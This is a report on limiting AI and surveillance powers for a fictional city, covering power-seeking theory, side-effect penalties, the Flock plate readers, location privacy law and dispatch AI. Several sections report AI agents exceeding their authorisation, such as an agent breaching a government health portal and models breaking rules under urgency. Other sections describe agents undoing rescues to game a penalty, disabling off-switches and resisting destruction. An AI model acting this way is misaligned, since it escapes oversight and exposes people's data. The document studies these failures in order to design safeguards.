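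The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and training seldom produces an optimal policy for a hard task. Turner has since said that focusing on optimal policies was a mistake. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds three criticisms:

- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking power from people, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would do.
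- The result depends on how the modeller draws shutdown. If a large network of harmless states replaces the single "off" state, the same theorem implies that most agents will enter the network and stay there, counting sheep.
- Shufflings are not equally likely. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her did not come by those values through a lucky shuffle, and training also makes some values much likelier than others.

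Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "an element of truth" in the claim, but shows that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power.

Thorstad disputes the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity, which has to establish far more than that a dispatcher would open a database. He notes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. A dispatcher scored only on arrival time has no second objective to restrain it unless the council adds one. The council also knows what the dispatcher's objective is, so it doesn't need to reason about shuffled rewards. It can run the dispatcher in simulation with and without each data source and measure how much the score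 improves. The sources that improve the score most need the strictest controls.

### Penalties for changing what is possible

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the objective. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent *r* − β*d* at each step, where *r* is the reward for its task, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline:

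*d* = the average over all states *y* of max[0, reach(baseline, *y*) − reach(now, *y*)]

The function "reach" ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when it takes more steps to get to *y*. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for destroying possibilities, and the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the penalty also applies to irreversible changes that other people make, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such penalties led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. With the same baseline, Port Ellery's dispatcher might send a crew to stop a resident from felling his own tree.

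The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the system had never acted. That removes the reason to interfere with the tree, but it can penalise the system for rescuing people. A man in cardiac arrest would have died without an ambulance, so saving him makes the world differ from the baseline for as long as he lives. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Whenever the rescue was penalised at all, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which returned the world to the baseline. They call this offsetting. A dispatch system rewarded when the ambulance arrives could raise its score by recalling the crew before they had treated the man.

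A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The dispatcher is then penalized at most once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it. To catch delayed harm, the dispatcher must also simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. But this baseline treats whatever the system has already done as normal, so the dispatcher isn't penalized for leaving a road closed after the fire engine has passed, or for keeping a database open for a year after opening it.

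Relative reachability also ignores gains, so it might not charge for opening the database at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that does, called attainable utility preservation:

*R*AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Each *Q*ᵢ measures how well the system could pursue some other goal *i* after taking action *a* or doing nothing (∅). The vertical bars mean that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because an agent that avoids shutdown gains abilities compared with one that accepts it. The other goals can be arbitrary. In small simulated grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent damage such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

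Suppose the dispatcher has five such goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and λ is 0.67, the value used in most of the tests. Opening a database raises each goal to 12, so the penalty is 0.67 × 10/50, or about 0.13. Sending the last free ambulance to a heart attack lowers each goal to 8, and the penalty is the same because the formula has no term for what the council authorised. The penalty is only subtracted from the dispatcher's reward, so a large enough improvement in arrival time will outweigh it.

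Raising λ isn't a safe fix. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing ended its ability to pursue anything else and the penalty for that exceeded the reward. A dispatch system that cautious might not send ambulances. The simplest version of the method also failed to protect an off-switch. It calculated effects only one step ahead, and since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it now appeared to change little. The penalty was 1 when it should have been about 250.

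### Objectives that count people's power

These penalties measure what the system can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective based on what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, simplify the formulas. The power of one person, *h*, is

*I*ₕ = log₂ Σ *C*²

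where *C* is the person's chance of attaining a given goal, discounted for delay, and the sum covers every goal the person might have. The system doesn't need to know which goals people actually hold. A resident who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has 2 bits of power, and a prisoner with only one possible outcome has none. Squaring *C* favours reliability: two certain outcomes give 1 bit, while four that each succeed half the time give 0.

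The formula for a whole population is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ)

and a further one adds up *P* over time and uncertain futures. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the objective protects people with little power. If ξ is 1, taking away someone's last bit outweighs any gain for one other person who also started with 1 bit. For one resident's last bit to outweigh any gain to all 399,999 others in Port Ellery, ξ would have to be at least 18.6. An objective can thus come close to setting a limit.

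But it protects everyone equally, including people whom the police have good reason to stop. Suppose a woman calls because her husband is breaking down the door. She has no options and he has four. If officers arrest him, she has four and he has none, so *P* is unchanged. The long-term formula would probably favour sending the police, because he might kill her, whereas he would leave the cell in a day or two. It would still not account for his guilt or whether the arrest was lawful.

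The 2025 version comes close to Pettit's idea of domination. In it, people plan as if the system will take the worst action it has not ruled out, so they achieve less when it has ruled out little. A binding commitment not to point drones at gardens would therefore raise residents' power, even if the dispatcher would never have pointed them there.

Heitzig and Potham predict other welcome behaviour from small mathematical models. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the system would ask for confirmation once before acting. They also predict behaviour that Port Ellery couldn't accept. The system would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might gain more power for itself than for anyone else, or give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and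 Potham haven't yet tested the approach in large settings with real people, and they call for independent attempts to break it.

An objective that counts only the user's power can harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that empowered its user disempowered a bystander. Adding the bystander's power to the objective helped the bystander in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also left the user worse off overall. A dispatcher faces the same conflict when sending a drone to help a caller would mean flying it over the neighbours' gardens.

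### Agents that exceeded their authorisation

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. It may also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

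OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the notice went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and that the responsible agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. If Port Ellery's dispatcher opened records it shouldn't, the people in those records would depend on someone reading the logs much sooner.

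Unlike a single breach, experiments can show how often agents exceed their authority, though only in artificial settings. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule, the fine and the pressure on the assistant, and ran each request 25 times.

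Ten of the twelve models always obeyed the rule when it was a plain command with no mention of a fine. Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine cut one model's compliance with the plain command from 100% to 34%, apparently because it compared the fine with the savings. This is a reason to keep any penalty for intrusion out of the text that states a limit.

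Urgency reduced compliance the most. When the rule was worded as a fact, the fine was small and the user pleaded a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked, but only one model recovered fully and three stayed at zero. The exact rates may not carry over to emergency dispatch, because the task was buying toner and most of the models were openly available ones that a company might adapt. Urgency is still a concern there, since dispatchers work under it all day. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers, who would have to check nearly every request in a control room.

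In 96% of cases where the model broke the rule, it at least mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. An auditor who read the explanations would therefore have found most of the violations, but only after the assistant had recommended the wrong supplier.

### Permissions outside the system's control

Ordinary access controls use separate software to check each of the system's requests and refuse any that the council hasn't permitted. They therefore don't depend on the system's objective or on whether it follows instructions.

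| Control | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of data sources and actions | Use of anything the council has not approved | Almost none for listed items; anything else is unavailable until someone adds it |
| Permissions that expire | Access that outlasts the call that justified it | None until the expiry time, then a renewal if the incident is still going on |
| No power to grant itself access | The system lengthening its own list or renewing its own permissions | A wait for an authorised person, perhaps many minutes at night |
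| Human approval for each step that affects a person | Intrusions that the list allows in general but that this call does not justify | The approver's time at every such step |

The list has to cover actions as well as sources. A list of approved websites for health research might well have included the Medicare portal, because many of its figures are public. Limiting the agent to reading published tables there would have kept it out of the other files, provided that separate software enforced the limit.

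Expiring permissions address the weakness of the third baseline, under which access becomes normal once the system has it. If permission to see a caller's location ends when the call closes, nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The AI dispatcher must not be able to reopen a closed call or have another automated system fetch the data, because either would amount to granting itself access.

Human approval is the slowest control. Suppose the dispatcher makes 12 queries on a typical call, three of which open records about a named person, and each approval takes 20 seconds. Approving only those three adds one minute to the call, while approving all 12 adds four. At 60 calls an hour, even three approvals per call would occupy a single approver for the full hour, and calls would soon queue. An approver under that pressure might also start approving everything.

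Most of the delay needn't affect patients. The council can authorise the dispatcher to send an ambulance at once, using only the caller's words, the phone's location and the vehicle map. Requests to open someone's records or fly a drone over gardens can wait for approval while the crew is on the road. When a call needs a source that isn't on the list, a call handler can check that source under her own authority and enter only the relevant fact, for example, that the man at the address has a firearms licence. This may take her a minute or two, but the dispatcher never gets access to the register.

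## Limiting what may be collected, searched, linked and kept

Software permissions can keep the dispatcher out of the firearms register, but the call handler who checks the register could also look up her neighbour. Much surveillance involves people who already have access, including officers, analysts, contractors and other police forces. To restrict these people as well as the software, Port Ellery can set rules on what data the city collects, who may search it and why, which databases anyone may link, and how long the data is kept.

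### Rules at each point

Suppose the city installs 100 licence-plate readers and each scans 5,000 passing cars a day. Short of having no cameras, the strictest rule on collection is to keep only plates that match a watchlist of stolen cars and wanted drivers. The cameras discard all other plates, so most residents leave no record. But this rule protects residents only while the watchlist stays short. If officers can add plates without approval, or a later police chief adds everyone with unpaid parking fines, the same cameras will track far more people. Live facial recognition has the same weakness. A watchlist also can't help when police learn of a crime after the car has gone, which gives them a real reason to want every scan kept.

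If the city does keep everything, it can restrict searches. Under a warrant rule, a judge decides beforehand whether the police have enough evidence to search. This is slow, though, and a loosely worded warrant leaves officers to decide how far the search goes.

A less demanding rule lets officers search whenever they like if they enter a reason or a case number. This requirement blocks very few searches, so it works only if someone checks the entries afterwards. If officers run 2,000 searches a month and an auditor examines 100 at random, an officer who looks up a former partner's plate once has a 95% chance of not being audited. Even if the auditor picks that search, the officer may have entered the number of a real case, so the auditor has to compare the plate with the case file. Software that flags odd patterns, such as one officer's repeated searches for the same plate, would catch persistent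 offenders more reliably.

Rules on linking matter because two harmless records can reveal a lot together. A plate reader shows that a car stopped near a clinic at 9:10 every Tuesday, and the vehicle register shows who owns it. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), written for the civil liberties group ACLU of Massachusetts, describes commercial systems that pull data from many devices into one central database and add facial recognition. Epstein accepts that some of these tools have valid uses but finds few safeguards in place. A ban on connecting databases is easy to get around, because anyone with access to both can look up a plate in one and type it into the other. An AI agent could do this in seconds using only permitted queries. The council therefore has to limit which combinations of databases any one person or agent can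 open for the same case.

Deletion dates limit how far back a search can go. Port Ellery's cameras would produce 500,000 records a day, so the city would hold 15 million if it kept them for 30 days and 3.5 million if it kept them for seven. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate records within three minutes. The website Breached.company favours this rule because it still allows an alert for a stolen car but prevents a database of past movements. Under that rule, Port Ellery would hold about 1,000 records at a time. But if a witness remembered a murderer's number plate the next morning, the police would already have deleted the records from the time of the murder.

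Deletion also removes only the city's own copy. Another agency that downloaded the records on the second day may keep them for years. A week of records is enough to show where most people work, sleep and worship.

### Flock's licence-plate network

The American company Flock Safety sells license plate readers and search software to police forces, local governments and private users. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Flock once marketed the system as a ready-made tool for fighting crime. Most councils would approve its ordinary uses, such as finding a stolen car.

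A police force that uses Flock's cameras can also search data from cameras in other participating communities. *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the size of this network as central to its value, and reports the company's statement that more than 5,000 communities use its products. Users can now also search by keyword and for people, according to Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank-Harmon, 2026) argues that Flock promised to read licence plates and instead built surveillance that can track dissenters. This is function creep if a council approved a few cameras to find stolen cars and never voted on the added capabilities.

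Immigration enforcement caused much of the conflict. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection access Illinois license plate data through a feature called National Lookup (cited in City of Berkeley police oversight board, 2026). In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, alleging that it had illegally shared Flock data with federal agencies.

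Flock says that each customer has "sole authority" over whether and with whom it shares data. Yet many city officials later discovered that they had been sharing more widely than they realized, and that federal agencies including the Border Patrol had searched their records, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a city may control a setting without understanding what it does. Port Ellery should therefore require sharing to be off until the council votes to approve a named partner.

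Individual officers have also misused plate readers. Fortune (2026) cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found more than 50 officers accused of misuse, including cases in which officers tracked former partners. Some of the accused officers had been charged or convicted. The figure covers plate readers in general, and the number of undetected cases is unknown.

Flock's logs record which agency ran a search and the reason it gave. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used such records to report that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched cameras across the country for a woman and had given the reason that she had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. The log did not prevent the search, which came to light because an officer stated the reason frankly. The entry "missing person" would probably have drawn no attention.

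Some failures do not appear in search logs. Police in Eugene, Oregon, ordered one camera shut down, but Flock reactivated it. Berkeley's oversight board notes that the police learned of this from a community member, not from the company.

Flock has since cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven and begun requiring a case code before officers can open stored data. These changes leave less data to search and discourage officers from searching out of curiosity, but they don't narrow the purposes for which an agency may search. The company says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in the past year. Even if these figures are right, they don't measure how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. *Procurement Power* (Hamid, 2025) reports that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the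 cameras worked and received none.

Many places have stopped using the system:

- Austin, Texas, let its trial expire in July 2025, after residents objected to a network that immigration authorities used.
- Hillsborough, North Carolina, announced in October 2025 that it had left, over contract language that might have let Flock disclose its data.
- Mountain View, California, ended its contract in February 2026 by a unanimous vote, over unauthorised access.
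- Cambridge, Massachusetts, Eugene, and Fitchburg, Wisconsin, have also withdrawn.

Texas and Florida have significantly restricted the use of Flock cameras statewide, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Other places, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, still use them.

The total depends on what is counted. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and non-renewals as well as terminations. By late August 2026 it listed 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them from that month. The Institute for Justice's *ALPR Camera Contract Cancelations* (2026) lists 284 cancelled contracts. It covers every plate-reader company but leaves out places that only paused or changed supplier. Flock says new city contracts have outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one this year, so its network may still be growing.

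Cancelling a camera contract doesn't always stop the data collection. Hughes's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (2026) reports that police departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. When commissioners in Hood County, Texas, voted to remove theirs, a local constable announced that he would cover the cameras until they were gone, according to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026). Other cities have replaced Flock with Axon, a competitor, but their residents may be no better protected unless those cities also change their rules on searching, sharing and deletion. Port Ellery's contract should state who switches the cameras off, who confirms that they are off, and what happens to the stored data.

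### Location data under the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment limits some of this, though less for cars than for phones. It applies to government searches, and for decades the Supreme Court held that getting a customer's records from a company was usually not a search. Under this third-party doctrine, people who gave information to a bank or telephone company took the risk that the company would pass it on.

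*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone locations. Police had obtained records of the cell sites (phone masts) that a suspect's phone had connected to. These records gave his location about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, for which police generally need a warrant. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere, that companies record everyone's location and not only suspects', and that police can use the records to trace past movements. It also reasoned that people don't really share this information, since they can hardly live without a phone. The Court did not decide whether police could get less than seven days of data without a warrant.

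The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) answered that question on 29 June. In 2019 a man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, after apparently talking on a phone outside. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google complied in three steps:

1. It provided anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. There were 19.
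2. For nine of those phones, it provided anonymous data over two hours, including movements outside the area.
3. It provided identifying details for three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

Six of the nine justices rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court pointed out that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. She added that a time limit gives little protection when police can pick any few hours from a database of everyone's movements. The Court also held that the third-party doctrine did not apply, even though users had to switch on Google's location history themselves. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but reasoned that the records were among Chatrie's own "papers and effects", which the Amendment protects by name.

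The Court left it to the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid. A valid warrant requires probable cause and must describe precisely what the police may search. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the second and third steps failed this test because the officers themselves chose which phones to pursue. They first asked for more data and account details for all 19 phones, and accepted fewer phones only because Google insisted. For three of the nine phones in the second step, the data showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

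Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) considers that outcome almost certain. Police now normally need a warrant for a phone's location history, however short the period, but the article notes that nobody yet knows whether they can draft a valid geofence warrant, which covers a whole area. The ruling leaves room for searches without a warrant in a genuine emergency.

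A technical change protected Google's users more than the ruling did. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing location history on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Many other apps still send location data to their makers, so police can serve the same kind of warrant on those companies.

*Chatrie* does not settle whether police need a warrant to search plate-reader records. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car with the help of a radio beeper, and Knotts lost because anyone can see a car on a public road. The Court distinguished that case because a phone also goes into homes and doctors' surgeries. Flock's cameras mostly record cars in public, which favours the police. But *Knotts* involved a simple device that helped officers follow one car, and the court left open how the law would treat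 more sweeping surveillance. A network that records millions of cars and lets police search their past movements has much in common with the phone records in *Carpenter*. Port Ellery's council can require a warrant for any search of a car's past movements, except in emergencies, without waiting for a court to decide.

### Searching for some people while protecting others

A warrant can limit whose records the police open, but an arrest may still expose someone they never suspected. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a person with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to both an uncle who specialises in it and a doctor in a small town. If police arrest both doctors for fraud connected with the disease, the neighbours may work out that this person links them and has the disease.

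*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) presents a search that limits this kind of leak. In its model, the police already hold data on a network of people and their contacts, such as phone calls. Everyone in the network is either targeted, for example as a member of a terrorist group, or protected. The police can learn which a person is only by investigating them, and they can carry out only a limited number of investigations. The search should find targeted people without its results revealing much about any protected person's contacts.

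The privacy guarantee adapts differential privacy, a standard from computer science under which changing any one person's data barely affects the result of an analysis. Applied to everyone, this would defeat the purpose, because the result of a police search should depend heavily on who the criminals know. Protected differential privacy therefore applies only to protected people. Take two networks, *G* and *G*′, that have the same targeted people and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. For any set *S* of possible results, the search *A* must satisfy

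Pr[*A*(*G*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*G*′) ∈ *S*]

where Pr means probability, *e* is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Kearns and colleagues call *e*^ε the risk multiplier. If it is 1.22, a result that would have had a 10% chance of occurring if your contacts were completely different has at most a 12.2% chance with your real ones.

The search works as follows:

1. Start with one known target and investigate that person's contacts. Whenever one of them turns out to be a target, investigate their contacts too, and continue until there is nobody left to check. This finds the whole group, meaning all the targets who are connected to one another through other targets.
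2. To find another group, give everyone not yet investigated a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share. Add random noise to each score.
3. Investigate people in order of their noisy scores until one turns out to be a target, then return to step 1.

The police act only on the list of confirmed targets. The first step needs no noise because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets. Protected people's contacts can affect who gets investigated in that step, but not who ends up on the list. Moving to a new group does need noise, because a protected person, such as a patient with two doctors, may be the only link between two groups. The noise makes it uncertain whether that link led the police to the new group.

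Kearns and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Its scale, which equals the average size of the noise, is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one protected person's contacts can change a target's score. They prove that a search which finds *k* separate groups satisfies protected differential privacy with a total privacy loss of (*k* − 1)ε. The first group adds nothing to the loss, since the police began with one of its members, and each further group adds ε. The total loss does not depend on how many people the police investigate or identify.

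Suppose that Port Ellery's police score people by shared contacts. Changing one protected person's contacts can alter a score by at most 1, so Δ is 1. With noise of scale 20, ε is 1/20, or 0.05. Finding five groups takes four jumps, so the total loss is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and the risk multiplier is *e*^0.2, or about 1.22.

| Groups found | Total privacy loss | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
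| 5 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 1.92 |
| 50 | 2.45 | 11.6 |

The guarantee is therefore much stronger when police are looking for one large gang than when they are looking for 50 burglars who work alone. The paper's appendix analyses a version of the search that can give up after too many fruitless investigations, which needs four times as much noise in the scores for the same ε. If the city used that version and kept the scale at 20, its multiplier for five groups would be about 2.2.

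Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together. None of the actors was a real target, so the researchers simulated targets by spreading an infection from one actor along these links, then randomly making some of the infected immune, which split the rest into groups. They ran the noisy search 200 times in each setting and compared it with the same search without noise.

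When one group was much larger than the rest, the noisy search found almost as many targets as the search without noise for the same number of investigations, and its risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17. The noisy search fell further behind when the targets were spread over several fairly large groups, although some of its runs beat the search without noise. When all the groups were small, both searches spent most of their investigations on protected people and found few targets. The multiplier stayed below 2 throughout. Results were similar for a network of 956,043 scientific authors. But the simulation spread target status from person to person through contacts, which made contacts useful for finding targets. Real burglars may have less in common with the people they call, which would make contacts less useful for finding them.

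### Why the guarantee also needs a cap

The guarantee limits what other people can learn from the results, but it does not restrict the police, who hold the entire network of contacts from the start. It also does not protect targeted people, so whoever defines "targeted" decides who is excluded. If Port Ellery let its police chief count everyone at an unauthorised protest as a target, the search could expose those people's contacts with one another and still satisfy the guarantee.

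The model also requires investigations to be secret and never wrong. Kearns, Roth and colleagues explain in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, the journal version of the paper, that the model fits intercepted emails but not interviews with someone's family and colleagues, because people would learn something from the interviews themselves. Most local police work is visible in this way. The required secrecy prevents people from challenging an investigation, because they don't know about it.

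Kearns and colleagues also point out that investigating everybody satisfies the definition perfectly. Such a search finds every target without using the network, so nobody's contacts can affect the result. Its privacy loss is zero and its risk multiplier is exactly 1. If Port Ellery had 100 targets among its 400,000 residents, checking everyone would score better on this measure than the noisy search, which has a multiplier of 1.22, even though the police would investigate 399,900 innocent people.

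The researchers reject universal checks because the checks may cost too much and society may not accept them. But the formal definition does not rule them out, and cost becomes a weaker safeguard when software can read a person's messages for a few pennies. A specification that required only that the risk multiplier be low would therefore permit background checks on the whole city. The specification also needs a cap on the number of investigations, such as 500 per search.

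The council has to set the cap and the noise together, because noise leads the police to investigate some people who have little connection with any target. Kearns and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between informational privacy (how much the results reveal) and intrusion (the investigations themselves). More noise protects people's contacts better but means investigating more innocent people to find the same number of targets. Under a cap of 500 investigations, the police can't make up for extra noise by investigating more people, so they will usually find fewer targets.

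## Starting, bounding and ending emergency powers

Emergencies need their own rules because delay can kill, which is why England set a response target for its ambulances. A cap of 500 investigations may suit a search for burglars, but it could stop the police too early when a child is missing. People in emergencies often can't consent, either. A man in cardiac arrest can't agree to a phone trace, and nobody has time to ask every household under a drone's flight path. If Port Ellery's specification ignores emergencies, staff will break its rules when a life is at stake, without any agreed limits on how far they may go.

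Powers granted in a crisis tend to outlast it. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs in November 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. It let police hold suspects for up to a week without charge. The Act was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it.

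### What to decide before an emergency

The council should first decide who can declare an emergency. This must never be the AI dispatcher, which scores better with more data and could learn to grade ordinary calls as emergencies. A call handler can decide for a single call, because she has heard the caller. For a flood or a riot, a named official outside the police should decide, because the police also gain powers from the declaration. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for American police forces, describes drones that launch automatically when a sensor such as a gunshot detector raises an alert, so no person decides whether there is an emergency.

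The declaration should then activate only powers that the council has already approved and national law allows. A phrase such as "all necessary measures" would leave the choice to whoever is under the most pressure. The declaration also should not raise the value that the patrol planner assigns to preventing crime, because enforcement can jump when the stakes rise, as it did when crime doubled in the pricing example. Each declaration also has to name a place and, where possible, a person. The place should be specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "the streets around Mill Lane school" rather than "the northern estates".

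Emergency powers should end at a set time unless someone renews them, and renewal should get harder over time. South Africa's constitution ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which takes an ordinary majority the first time and 60% after that. When there is no time to get approval first, the rules can require it soon afterwards, as European Union law does for urgent police use of live facial recognition.

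Finally, the council has to decide what happens to the data after a search ends. Video, phone locations and names can remain stored for years after the emergency.

### AI that listens to emergency calls

Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first emergency call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025). When they do recognise one, they can tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

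Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. From September 2018 to December 2019, a model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, second by second, how likely a cardiac arrest was. Dispatchers saw alerts for a random half of the calls it flagged. Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the alerts didn't make them any faster.

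The model itself caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, while the dispatchers caught 77.5%. But 82% of the alerts it sent them were false, which may be why they ignored some of the true ones. Acting on every alert in the trial would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional cardiac arrest caught. That would have increased such trips by only 2.7%, so a city with ambulances to spare could sensibly act on every alert, even though most are false.

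Later research has added little. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since January 2021. Eleven developed a new model, but none of the eleven tested it on independent data from elsewhere. The only other randomised trial, by Spangler and colleagues in Sweden, gave staff an AI risk score to use when ambulances were scarce. Staff prioritised patients correctly 68.3% of the time with the score and 62.5% without it, but Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

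Researchers have so far tested language models only on written scenarios and simulated calls. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with paramedics about which request was most urgent 76.5% of the time. In *DispatchMAS* (2026), physicians found the advice given in simulated calls appropriate in 91% of cases. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o Mini, but Port Ellery can't infer from this how its call handlers would respond to the models' alerts.

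A follow-up of cardiac-arrest software in regular use found that it often missed cases when there was a language barrier or the caller reported normal breathing. Port Ellery should therefore let an AI alert add an ambulance, but never cancel an ambulance because the AI raised no alert. It also needs a way to work without the software, which was unavailable for a quarter of calls in Copenhagen.

A false alert in these systems wastes an ambulance trip. When the response is a camera or an armed officer, the harm falls on people who never called for help.

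### Drones sent to calls

Techdirt's *police drones* reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies had the federal waivers needed to automate drone flights, though not all have started a programme. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that Oceanside, California, is adding two drones after a trial that halved response times for the most urgent calls.

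The best evidence comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, where the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran the first randomised trial of such drones between December 2025 and April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives early results from 652 flights. The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol cars. WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) reported an average of just over one minute from the county's dashboard, which probably measures from launch rather than from the call. Drones arrive sooner partly because their pilots listen to emergency calls live and launch before a dispatcher has processed them. Patrol crews could listen too, but they would still have to drive there.

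In the trial, the pilot decided in 19.5% of flights that no officer needed to attend. A former officer from Pearland, Texas, puts the share at 24% to 25% in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, and the manufacturer Skydio reports 41% for Lakewood, Colorado. Each force chooses which calls get a drone, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the trial's is the most trustworthy. Clearing a call without sending an officer can spare people an encounter with armed police, but a pilot looking down from 300 feet can also wrongly conclude that a caller doesn't need anyone to attend.

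The drone also passes over people who have nothing to do with the call. In Chula Vista, a WIRED investigation found that cameras recorded throughout each flight and that an average flight potentially exposed about 4,700 residents, according to Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*. Drones spent ten times as long over a typical block on the largely immigrant west side as over one on the east side.

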